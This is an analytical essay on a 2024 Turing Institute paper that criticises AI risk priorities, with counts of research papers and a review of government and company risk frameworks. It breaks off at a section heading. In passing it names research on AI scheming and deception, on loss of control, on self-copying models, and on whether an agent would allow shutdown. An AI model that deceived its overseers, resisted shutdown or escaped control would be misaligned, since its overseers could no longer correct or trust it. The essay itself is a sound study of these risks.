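# "Mapping the Individual, Social, and Biospheric Impacts of Foundation Models": the Turing Institute paper's critique of AI risk priorities and the replies to it

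## What the paper argues and what it was responding to

A foundation model is an AI model trained on very broad data so that its developer and others can adapt it to many uses. The GPT models behind ChatGPT are the best-known examples. Politicians and companies often speak instead of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Institute for Law & AI observes in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* that writers tend to use the two terms interchangeably. However, "foundation" suggests that other products are built on the model, while "frontier" suggests its position in a race.

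*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) argues that leading governance initiatives dwell on speculative catastrophes and neglect harms that researchers have already documented. Twelve researchers, most of them at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, presented the paper in June 2024 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms they found into 14 categories. A list of this kind, called a risk taxonomy, is the usual tool for showing regulators what can go wrong with AI.

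*Mapping the Individual, Social, and Biospheric Impacts of Foundation Models* presents the views of its twelve authors, not those of the Turing Institute. In August 2023, another Turing centre published a briefing, *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks. In it, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) asked the UK government to plan for present harms and longer-term risks within one framework.

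### The events of 2023

The paper responds to a series of events that included the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). Its signatories asked the world to make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories and their critics overlap more than the polemics suggest. One signatory, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, gave the Turing Institute as an affiliation and had co-written an article on language models in science that year with David Leslie, one of the paper's twelve authors.

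Domínguez Hernández and colleagues call the research behind the extinction claim scant and widely disputed. They hold that the claim nonetheless influenced two international initiatives, helped by heavy English-language press coverage. One was the UK's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), Britain convened it to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration there, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It defines the frontier as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, together with some narrower systems that could cause harm.

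The other initiative was the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of talks on generative AI among the G7 group of large democracies. The officials who drove both efforts presented frontier AI as a historical turning point, according to *Frontier AI power and the public interest*, an essay from the European University Institute (EUI).

Two weeks before the summit, Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who took part in it, complained about its agenda. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023) reports his objections that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI", that the government had let industry set the agenda, and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". On the summit's first day, the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, also rejected the narrower focus, calling on governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals, communities and institutions.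 Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, acknowledged the applause for her mention of current harms but objected that she had still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI".

### The critics it builds on

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues draw on four earlier critiques. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and asked for a sociotechnical one. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that "sociotechnical" means researchers should study a model's risks as part of the institutions and practices around it.

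Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger made a similar case before the summit, in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*. They noted that engineers who designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average male body produced cars that kill women at much higher rates. They expected the same kind of failure from a government that hires only technical experts to make AI safe. They also asked who decides that a system in use today is "low risk", and for whom.

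The paper cites Gina Helfrich for the point that talk of the frontier narrows the debate. Helfrich proposed dropping the term "frontier AI". Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres went furthest. On the page for DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, and they accuse the movement behind that drive of using the language of safety to evade accountability.

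These critics want different things. Lazar, Nelson, Vallor and Luger accept safety as a goal and want more kinds of expertise involved. Gebru and Torres distrust the people who set that goal. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues draw on both positions, so their paper reads in some places as a proposal for a better list of risks and in others as an accusation about power.

### The argument, step by step

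Put as a chain, the argument runs as follows.

1. Researchers have documented harms from foundation models at three levels: to individuals, to society and to the biosphere.
2. The most prominent governance initiatives, particularly in Europe and the US, concentrate on technical safety, on risks to adoption and on catastrophe.
3. That concentration hides harms that grow out of the unequal extraction of data, labour and natural resources. The authors call the distance between the documented harms and the risks that governments discuss a visibility gap.
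4. Risk assessment should therefore rest on evidence that people can observe at all three levels, and policy responses should match the level of the impact.

The authors support these steps unevenly. Their literature review bears on the first. The second is a claim about governments, but their database search covered academic papers and excluded official reports and other grey literature. They did not review government documents systematically, and inferred the governments' side of the gap from prominent examples.

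The paper both describes the third step and explains it, arguing that power dynamics, private interests and geopolitical priorities converged to set the agenda. Stilgoe's remark about the origin of "frontier AI" is consistent with that explanation. Another possible explanation is that governments already had laws on discrimination and privacy, so they called new meetings about the problem for which they had none. The paper does not test the two explanations against each other.

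An example in the paper shows why its authors care so much about who defines a risk. A company discovers that its software for screening job applicants makes racially biased recommendations. Policymakers and civil society see a threat to rights and equality, while the company may mainly see a threat to its reputation, which could lead to public distrust and slow adoption. Both are managing "risk", but a taxonomy written by the company could leave out the harm to the applicants even if everything in it were true.

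The fourth step is the most open to dispute because it assumes that a risk nobody has yet observed deserves less of a government's attention. Safety-focused researchers, whose main concern is preventing severe harm from advanced AI, reject that premise. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, compared AI with pandemics, which the public ignored before COVID-19. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, he said it was "not too early to put guardrails in place" and asked governments to confront extinction risk as well as immediate risks such as misinformation. He said this a year before the paper appeared, so he was replying to the general view, not to Domínguez Hernández and colleagues.

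The authors don't limit themselves strictly to what people can observe, either. They concede that the structural effects of AI, which work through institutions, markets and power relations, "are difficult to anticipate and measure", and they warn about erosion of democratic trust that may take years to show. Both camps extrapolate, but they disagree about which extrapolations governments should spend time on.

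### Three levels of harm

The three levels come from a bulletin on generative AI that Leslie wrote with Francesca Rossi in 2023 for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing. The association's special interest group on AI announced it that summer (ACM SIGAI, 2023). According to insideBIGDATA's *What Does the Commercialization of Generative AI Mean for Society?* (2023), the bulletin's central claim is that the rapid commercialisation of generative AI poses large-scale risks to individuals, society and the planet, and that these risks call for an internationally coordinated response. Leslie said at the time that many of the risks were old ones on a new scale.

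Domínguez Hernández and colleagues write that foundation models differ from earlier data systems in two respects. The first is scale, because a harm that hardly mattered in a small system can cross national borders in a large one. The second is embeddedness. Thousands of products are built on a few models, so a person harmed by a product may not know which model it uses.

Individual harms fall on an identifiable person. They may be physical, psychological or financial, or damage the person's dignity, reputation or rights. A model can reveal private details from its training data. Fraudsters can use one to write convincing personal messages in bulk. Isolated users can come to depend on a chatbot, and the authors cite reported cases of self-harm after toxic exchanges.

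At the social level, the authors distinguish three forms of harm. Some harms fall on a group, including members who never use the technology. In one study they cite, prompts containing the word "Muslim" led a model to produce violent language. Other harms damage relations between people, including their trust in what they read. Structural harms change who holds power, for instance when a few firms control the computing capacity and data that everyone else needs.

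Biospheric harms affect ecosystems, animals and the planet, and also people through them. Besides carbon emissions, they include the use of data collection to raise productivity on factory farms and the hacking of protected wildlife's tracking data by poachers.

An image generator can cause individual, social and biospheric harm. If it produces a demeaning picture of a community, the individual harm is the offence to a person who sees it. When many users generate such pictures, each picture has little effect, but together they can change how a society talks about the community and entrench the prejudice, which the authors see as structural discrimination. The pictures can also enter the public data from which developers train later models. Engineers call this feedback loop "data pollution" or "model collapse" and treat it as a problem of quality, while the authors add that it damages the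 information on which democratic life depends. Generating each picture also takes computing power, and the use of that power across many pictures adds up to harm to the biosphere.

The framework is most persuasive when it moves from individual to social harms, because it shows how a harm too small for any complaint procedure can still be large across a society. The move to biospheric harms works less well. Generating a fair and accurate picture uses as much electricity as generating a bigoted one, so removing all bias from the generator would not reduce the environmental harm, which depends on the number of images produced. The three levels help expose effects that a narrower assessment would miss, but those effects do not always share a cause.

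### Labour, minerals, energy and water

Much of the paper's moral argument rests on harms from the making of AI. The authors count global networks of data workers, who label training data, rate a model's answers and screen out violent or sexual material, among the things that made foundation models possible. They give unfair data-labelling practices as an example of a harm hidden by long supply chains. However, they have little to report about working conditions. Of the 167 papers they coded, they applied the label for invisible and badly treated data and moderation work to only one, a broad survey of generative AI's social impact.

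The authors argue that mining the rare earth elements and other minerals needed for computer hardware damages the environment, can break up local communities and can injure workers. Vulnerable communities in the global south bear most of the burden. The authors also repeat Scott Robbins and Aimee van Wynsberghe's warning about lock-in, which is that past a certain point a society can no longer change the materials and supply chains its AI infrastructure depends on, while the ecological damage keeps growing.

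The evidence cited here includes a 2016 study of mining and local communities in Jordan and a 2016 review of the health effects of indium and gallium, both older than the models in question. It supports the claim that mining for electronics and other uses does harm, but it cannot show how much of that harm is due to AI.

The paper gives numbers for energy, but they are old. The authors write that the computing power used to train large models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or more than a tenfold increase each year. Their sources date from 2018 and 2019, so the rate describes only the early part of the boom. They also compare the carbon emissions of training BERT, a Google language model from 2018, with those of one transatlantic flight. BERT is tiny next to models with hundreds of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, so the comparison doesn't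 indicate the footprint of a current model. It also leaves out the electricity that a model uses to answer questions after training. The authors note that data centres use a great deal of water for cooling, but they don't give a quantity.

The argument is mainly about who is harmed and who profits, so old figures weaken it less than they weaken the estimate of the total footprint. Everyone suffers some of the environmental harm, but pollution, displacement and the loss of local ecosystems fall hardest on communities that were already marginalised, while most of the money goes to the models' owners. That pattern could hold whether the total footprint was large or modest.

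### The objection to weighing total benefits against total harms

Because they are concerned with distribution, the authors reject the common defence that foundation models' overall benefits exceed their overall harms. They call this a strictly utilitarian calculation and object to it on two grounds.

The first is measurement. A slight, cumulative harm to the health of the planet reaches billions of people but is hard to perceive, while a severe harm to a few people is easy to see. As an invented example, if a model took 1,000 units of welfare from each of 1,000 people, the loss would be a million units. If it also took between 0.0001 and 0.01 units from each of 8 billion people, that second loss would be anywhere from 800,000 to 80 million units. The combined total therefore depends almost entirely on the harm to each of the 8 billion, which nobody can measure precisely.

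This is a good reason to distrust a confident total. But it also applies to benefits, which can be just as slight, widespread and hard to trace, and it is no reason to think the harms are greater rather than smaller.

The second ground is that adding up benefits and harms leaves the distribution of power out of the assessment. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues criticise a long 2021 survey of foundation models by Rishi Bommasani and many co-authors. They read Bommasani and colleagues as holding that the benefits of releasing large models, such as translation for poorly served languages, outweigh the risk of malicious misuse. The survey also acknowledges that few organisations can afford to build such models. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reply that this concentration is itself harmful, through widening inequality and economic dominance, and should be part of the assessment.

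A defender of release could answer that publishing a model is one of the few ways to reduce that concentration, because others can then build on it without paying to train their own. The authors anticipate a similar argument and maintain that most of the economic gain goes to a model's owner even when the owner adopts an open-source ethos.

They are less clear about what should replace the calculation, and they say that they prescribe no solutions. They offer an "integrative perspective", in which an assessor follows each harm across the three levels and resists turning everything into a quantified trade-off. That would make an assessment more complete, but a government with a limited budget could not use it to decide whether to spend the next pound on auditing image generators, inspecting data-labelling contractors or testing models for help with biological weapons.

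## What the counts of research papers show

The claim of a visibility gap rests on a count of research papers. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues recorded which harms each of 167 papers discusses and found that only two deal with extreme or catastrophic risk.

### How the authors counted

They collected papers in two ways. They started from eight core papers chosen among themselves and followed citations back to the works those papers cite and forward to later works that cite them. This gave them 64 papers, the latest from October 2023. They also searched five academic databases for English-language papers published between January 2018 and July 2023, and kept 114. Eleven papers turned up both ways, so the total is 167.

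The authors then took keywords from each paper's abstract. Three of them grouped the keywords under broader headings, which the whole team refined into 14 categories. "Spear phishing" and "jailbreaking", for example, both went under cybersecurity. Finally, they marked whether the harms in a paper fell on individuals, society or the biosphere. Papers typically raised three or more concerns, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The table gives eight of the 14 categories, each at the level where it appears most often.

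| Category of harm | Papers | Share of 167 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and societal prejudices | 71 | 42.5% |
| Misinformation, disinformation and propaganda | 45 | 26.9% |
| Unreliable performance | 43 | 25.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 37 | 22.2% |
| Privacy | 28 | 16.8% |
| Systemic social and economic harms | 24 | 14.4% |
| Environmental effects | 19 | 11.4% |
| Extreme or catastrophic risks | 2 | 1.2% |

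Domínguez Hernández and colleagues count 19 papers on misuse at the biospheric level and only 14 at the social level, without explaining why surveillance or violent content would harm the biosphere more often than society. The 19 may be a copying error, since their appendix names only 14 distinct misuse papers and the row directly above in the same table, for environmental effects, also reads 19.

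### What two papers out of 167 can show

One of the two papers on catastrophe, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, proposes testing models for dangerous capabilities. The other, by Anthony Barrett and colleagues, gives guidance on managing high-consequence AI risks. A count this small could easily change with different search terms or a different way of labeling the papers.

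The database search returned only papers whose title or abstract contained a term such as "foundation model", "large language model" or "general purpose artificial intelligence", together with "risk", "harm" or "ethic". Writers on catastrophe often use other words. For example, a paper about whether a superintelligent agent would let people switch it off need not contain the phrase "large language model".

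Besides grey literature, the database search excluded books, commentary and opinion pieces. Much of the writing about AI catastrophe takes those forms. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is a book, and *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes the online forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum as central platforms for some communities' discussions of AI safety. But the same rule also excluded work on present harms, including Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, which the Turing Institute paper cites elsewhere.

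The choice of core papers also matters, because following citations tends to turn up more of the same literature. The eight include a well-known critique of large language models co-written by Timnit Gebru and a taxonomy of language-model risks, and none has catastrophe as its main subject. But Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who signed the extinction statement, co-wrote three of the eight, so the selection wasn't simply partisan. The search also left out the main archive of computational linguistics, which may have lowered the count for bias, since that field publishes a good deal of work on bias in language models.

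The authors define their last category as "speculative far-reaching or irreversible adverse impacts", so almost any catastrophic risk they found would be speculative by definition. They put Emily Soice and colleagues' *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* under misuse instead, along with Markus Anderljung and colleagues' *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose subtitle is *Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety*. They also coded *Frontier AI Regulation* under bias, disinformation, phishing and toxic outputs, but not under extreme risk.

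A more generous count would add the two papers labelled "biological misuse" in the appendix and the seven labelled "dual use". None of these nine is among the original two, so the count would rise to 11 papers, or 6.6% of the total. That is probably too generous, since it includes two general surveys of language-model risks and an article on what ChatGPT means for bioethics. Counting only the papers whose titles point to a severe danger gives five, or 3%: the original two, Anderljung's, Soice's, and Jonas Sandbrink's on biological misuse.

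Bias has far more papers on any of these counts, more than six times as many as even the highest count of 11. But the 1.2% figure exaggerates the gap.

### What a low count means

Even a perfect count of papers would measure only how much attention a risk gets, which is a poor guide to its size because some risks are easier to study than others. Researchers can test a public chatbot for stereotypes with little more than a list of prompts. Nobody can observe a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and testing for the capabilities that might lead to one can require specialist knowledge or access that few academics have.

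A low count could mean that experts examined a risk and found little in it, or that few people have examined it. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues use both readings. They report that about a tenth of the papers cover environmental harm and conclude that the subject needs more research. They find even fewer papers on catastrophe, but take this as a sign that governments focus on it too much. There may be good reasons to treat the two differently, such as better evidence that the environmental harm is already happening, but those reasons would have to come from what the papers found rather than how many covered each topic.

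The counts are also low for some of the harms that the authors most want governments to notice. Only one paper deals with the working conditions of data workers, 12 (7.2%) with effects on the labour market, and two with monopolisation or the narrowing of the market, the same number as deal with catastrophe. A count of two doesn't show that governments worry too much about catastrophe, just as it doesn't show that the authors worry too much about monopoly. The exclusion of books and grey literature may partly explain the low count for data work, because journalists and advocacy groups have done much of the investigating.

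A more basic problem is that the authors did not sort government declarations, strategies and laws into the same 14 categories, so the shares for papers cannot be compared with shares for government documents. They say that they use the papers "solely as an indicator of the range of concerns" in the literature, and the data are adequate for that purpose. By mid-2023 researchers had plainly documented many harms besides catastrophe. But only the governments' own documents could show whether governments were ignoring those harms.

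### Larger counts

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh asked how much AI safety research is about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. They searched two databases for papers that combined an AI term with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and closed the search on 1 November 2023. They added papers by following citations, then cut nearly 2,800 candidates to 383 and sorted those into eight types of risk.

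The largest group of papers concerned noise and outliers, meaning messy or unusual data that cause a model to make mistakes. The smallest group concerned undesirable behaviour. It included the few papers that directly discuss existential risk, which consider in theoretical terms how a malevolent or superintelligent system might emerge and how people could contain it.

Kasirzadeh argued in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, published by Tech Policy Press, that a credible safety agenda should still consider unlikely catastrophes but emphasize risks that engineers can already measure and reduce.

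The search terms account for some of this result. "Robust" is a common word in statistics and engineering, so searching for it favours papers on reliability, although Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh dropped any paper that gave no safety motive. They also left out most preprints and all forum posts. Still, their review weakens one step in the argument for a visibility gap. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues criticise governments for dwelling on "technical matters of safety" and on catastrophe, and treat the two as parts of one narrow focus, but much of the technical safety research in the review deals with the failings of current systems.

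*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) is the largest and most recent count. It classified 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers also rose, from 318 to 1,213, but their share stayed between 5% and 7%, so safety overtook ethics in 2025. In 2023, safety papers were still only 1.5% of the total. Most of the rise in safety papers came after Domínguez Hernández and colleagues had finished collecting their sample, so it is a poor guide to what researchers work on now.

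Little of the new safety research is directly about catastrophe, however. Three topics account for 72% of the 2,182 safety papers:

- interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model (761 papers)
- red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (422)
- alignment training, or training a model to behave as people intend (398)

By contrast, Silva and Oduro found 14 papers on scheming and deception, 11 on testing for dangerous capabilities, two on controlling models that may work against their operators, and one on biological risk. These 28 papers make up 1.3% of safety research.

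That figure is low partly because it counts only each paper's main topic, and some researchers study interpretability because they worry about catastrophe. Conference proceedings also omit work that companies and institutes publish themselves. Silva and Oduro cite one of the best-known papers in the area, Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, as a preprint.

Of 4,226 ethics papers, 58 (1.4%) are mainly about labour and data work and 33 (0.8%) about environmental and societal impact, while 42.1% are about fairness and discrimination. At these conferences, ethics researchers gave labour and the environment about as little attention as safety researchers gave catastrophe. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues accuse governments of neglecting the harms of extraction, but their own research community has mostly neglected these harms too.

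Other results support the critics' case. Only 11.3% of safety abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics abstracts. The coding rules widen that difference because they do not count a mention of catastrophic risk alone as harm to people.

The findings on race, the study's main subject, are harder to explain away. Eight safety papers mention race, but none mentions Black communities. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to make models behave well, harmed speakers of African American English. The researchers described these harms in the vocabulary of ethics, although safety measures had caused them.

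All these figures depend on a deliberately narrow definition. Silva and Oduro count a paper as safety research only if it aims to align, interpret or secure highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose this definition because it resembles the one in AI companies' safety frameworks. They normally class papers on bias in language models as ethics research.

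They also used a language model to classify the papers from their titles and abstracts alone. A second model agreed with it on 98% of the decisions about which papers to keep at the first screening, and on 85% of the next decisions, about whether safety or ethics was a real goal of the paper or just a side note. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was only 0.46 for that second set of decisions. One author reviewed 131 disagreements across all the labels and sided with the original model in 96. These checks would not catch papers that both models misclassified in the same way.

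### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, defined safety more broadly to include general work on robustness and explanation. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from 102,329 at 12 conferences. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both.

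Silva and Oduro later found that their own collection included 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety. Silva and Oduro had classed only 27.3% of these as safety, while the two studies agreed on 81.1% of the ethics papers. Claims about how big AI safety has become, or whether it has overtaken ethics, therefore depend heavily on how researchers define safety.

Roytburg and Miller focused mainly on collaboration. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, either safety or ethics. A few people provided many of the connections between the camps. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher.

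Most of the concentration behind the 58% figure exists because a few prolific authors connect everybody. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random across the same network, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains.

The number of co-authorship steps between researchers is better evidence of a divide, though it shows only a moderate one. Within five steps, 16.9% of the possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher were connected, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were assigned at random.

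Roytburg and Miller believe that each community, working alone, gives policymakers an incomplete picture. This is plausible, and would be a less sinister explanation of the visibility gap than private interests, but co-authorship data can't test it. The data also can't show how the two camps regard each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, distinguish four ways of dealing with the tension: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence, and critical bridging, which they favour. Only bridging is likely to lead to joint papers, so researchers who attack the other camp, ignore it or peacefully leave it alone would look much the same in a co-authorship network.

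## Which harms official and company risk lists include

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues inferred one half of the visibility gap from examples. Anyone can check that half, because governments and companies publish lists of AI risks. Three texts from 2023 come from the initiatives their paper criticises. They are the Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government; the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a set of voluntary G7 guidelines for organisations that build the most advanced models; and the UK government's discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, written to support the Bletchley summit.

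The governments at Bletchley also started a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio. Its first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out in January 2025. The second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026. Because both reports are long, the table checks only their section headings, so a harm marked "no section" may still be mentioned in passing.

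| Text | Job losses | Data workers' conditions | Concentration of power | Bias | AI's environmental cost | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hiroshima Process code, 2023 | No | No | No | Yes | One mention | Yes |
| UK discussion paper, 2023 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bengio, 2025 | Yes | No section | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
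| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | No section | No section | No section | No section | Yes |

### The texts of 2023

The countries at Bletchley named fairness, bias mitigation, privacy and human rights, and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". But they mostly welcomed the work that other international forums were already doing on these issues. Their own agenda, set out at the end of the declaration, is to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI's safety risks and develop policies to deal with them. The lack of a similar agenda for everyday harms supports the critics more than a count of the topics mentioned would. The declaration mentions climate and biodiversity only as problems that AI might help to solve.

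The Hiroshima Process code lists seven groups of risk that developers should test for. These include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city, as well as bias, discrimination, disinformation and violations of privacy. The code mentions "environmental and climate impacts" once, in a passage about tools for reducing risk, and workers once, as people who need training to benefit from AI.

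The UK discussion paper fits the critics' description less well. It has headings for labour-market disruption, bias and market concentration as well as for misuse and loss of control. It warns that concentrated market power could erode democratic norms, and calls catastrophic loss of control "hypothetical and hotly disputed".

However, the paper supports the complaint in two ways. The authors named a loss of trust in AI as the overarching risk because it would deny people the technology's benefits. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues object to this habit of treating harm as a threat to adoption. The authors also compared AI companies, which may spend too little on safety, to polluters who don't bear the full cost of their carbon emissions, but they never mentioned AI's own emissions.

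A companion paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, covers the environment in a sentence or two. It notes that AI's growing energy needs could affect the environment and concedes that more attention to energy use would have complemented the work. It covers jobs in more detail, with one of its five scenarios for 2030 describing automation that works as intended but still causes unemployment and poverty. The paper also makes a version of the critics' argument, saying that to focus on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient". For a fuller account of current risks, it refers readers to several other bodies, including the Alan Turing Institute.

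The 2023 texts support a narrower criticism than the one in the Turing Institute paper. Governments covered bias, and British officials also covered jobs and market power. Nearly all the texts left out the harms of making AI, namely the treatment of data workers and the energy, water and minerals that the technology consumes.

### From thirteen risks to eight

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* is the broadest official list of the five. Bengio and 95 other experts sorted 13 risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which come from the widespread use of AI rather than from any one model. The systemic risks involved the labour market, market concentration, the environment, privacy, copyright and the gap in AI research between countries. The experts reported that AI's growing use of computing power had rapidly increased its consumption of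 energy, water and raw materials, with no clear sign of slowing.

A year later the list had shrunk to eight risks. Bengio and colleagues kept the same three headings but dropped bias, market concentration, the environment, privacy, copyright and the research gap. They added one, the risk to human autonomy. The section on autonomy deals largely with effects on people who use AI now, so the shorter list isn't limited to catastrophes. One example is a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. The section also covers emotional dependence on chatbots, which Domínguez Hernández and colleagues list among their individual harms.

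Bengio wrote in a foreword that the team had consulted widely and chosen to focus on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The report would complement other work, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel on AI. Bengio and colleagues argue that policymakers most need help where scientific understanding is most limited, because waiting for conclusive evidence could leave society vulnerable. The Turing Institute paper takes nearly the opposite position, demanding observable evidence.

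The new scope is hard to apply consistently. The report still covers scams and fake intimate images, although their harm is well documented. It dropped the environment, even though the race to build larger models is one of the main reasons AI's energy use is rising. Still, people who shared the critics' concerns took part. Alondra Nelson, who co-wrote one of the critiques that the Turing Institute paper builds on, was a senior adviser to both editions, and the Turing Institute reviewed both. Neither role implies agreement with the choice of topics, but the scope probably did not narrow simply because critics were excluded.

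### Lists that make a company act

The lists that have consequences for developers are even narrower. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. It requires signatories with the most advanced models to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Large-scale discrimination could qualify, but only if a company identifies it as a systemic risk of its own model.

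Companies have written lists of their own, usually called frontier safety frameworks. Most contain if-then rules. For example, if a model can give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon, the company must tighten its security and restrict how people can use the model. Under these rules, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that kind of help in testing.

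Bengio and colleagues listed the risks that 12 of these frameworks covered. Eleven covered biological or chemical weapons, and eleven covered cyberattacks or malware. Nine covered loss of control or abilities that could contribute to it, such as automating AI research. Three covered manipulation and only two discrimination. None listed job losses, data workers' conditions, concentration of power or environmental cost.

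The two company lists that covered discrimination were NVIDIA's and Cohere's. NVIDIA lists "unlawful discrimination at scale" and gives each model a risk score from one to five. Models that score five need approval from an independent committee. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, includes illegal discriminatory outcomes among the harms of ordinary use and grades each harm by how likely and how severe it is in context.

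### Published taxonomies are broader

Researchers who set out only to classify risks include structural harms much more often. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) had collected 65 published classifications of AI risk by March 2025 and sorted their contents into 24 categories. The table shows the share that include each of seven categories.

| Category | Share of the 65 classifications |
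|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% |
| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 41% |
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 41% |
| Environmental harm | 38% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 25% |

About 31 of the classifications include AI that pursues its own goals and about 25 include environmental harm, a small difference. The average classification covers only eight of the 24 categories, so omissions are normal. The count is limited because it gives a classification nobody uses the same weight as one that guides a regulator.

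Even this broad scheme has no separate category for data workers. The closest category covers inequality and job quality, and Slattery and colleagues define it by how the widespread use of AI affects employment. That definition is a poor fit for how contractors treat the people who label data before a model exists.

The visibility gap is therefore real. It is widest between documents that describe risks and documents that commit a developer to act on them, and it does not closely match the division between researchers and governments.

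### Should the lists that trigger action be longer?

Safety-focused researchers have a practical reason for keeping such lists short. A rule that can delay or stop a model's release must be based on a danger that someone can test for in that model. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reserves its thresholds for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Help with a biological weapon arguably meets all five conditions, but job losses do not, because they depend on how employers use a model and how the labour market responds. Bengio and colleagues note that it is often hard to predict whether a given system will replace workers, assist them or create new work.

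Defenders also argue that governments can leave discrimination, privacy and working conditions to existing laws. Companies divide the work similarly. Microsoft's framework, for instance, lets models that score low or medium for dangerous capabilities go ahead under the company's separate responsible AI programme.

Silva and Oduro answer that a framework not only sorts models but also determines which tests companies build, and that those tests influence which research gets funded and published. Most frameworks have no threshold that would activate safeguards if a model disadvantaged Black users in housing, employment or criminal justice. Silva and Oduro also argue that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it, and they object that developers set the thresholds internally, without consulting the communities affected.

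The appeal to measurement is weaker than it looks for discrimination, because researchers have been measuring discrimination in AI systems for years. Silva and Oduro cite studies of a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care and of language models that showed prejudice against African American dialect. NVIDIA has shown that a company can put discrimination into a tiered framework. The catastrophic thresholds are also less exact than the defence suggests. Bengio and colleagues found that the frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk that aviation and nuclear power use.

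The defenders of short lists have the better argument on environmental and labour harms. Emissions, water use and lost jobs add up across thousands of products and many companies, so testing one model before release would rarely catch them. Reporting rules for data centres or labour standards for contractors would suit these harms better. But this justifies a short list only if somebody writes those rules. Existing law is more likely to protect a job applicant in the developer's country than a data labeller working for a subcontractor abroad.

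### Structural change as a route to catastrophe

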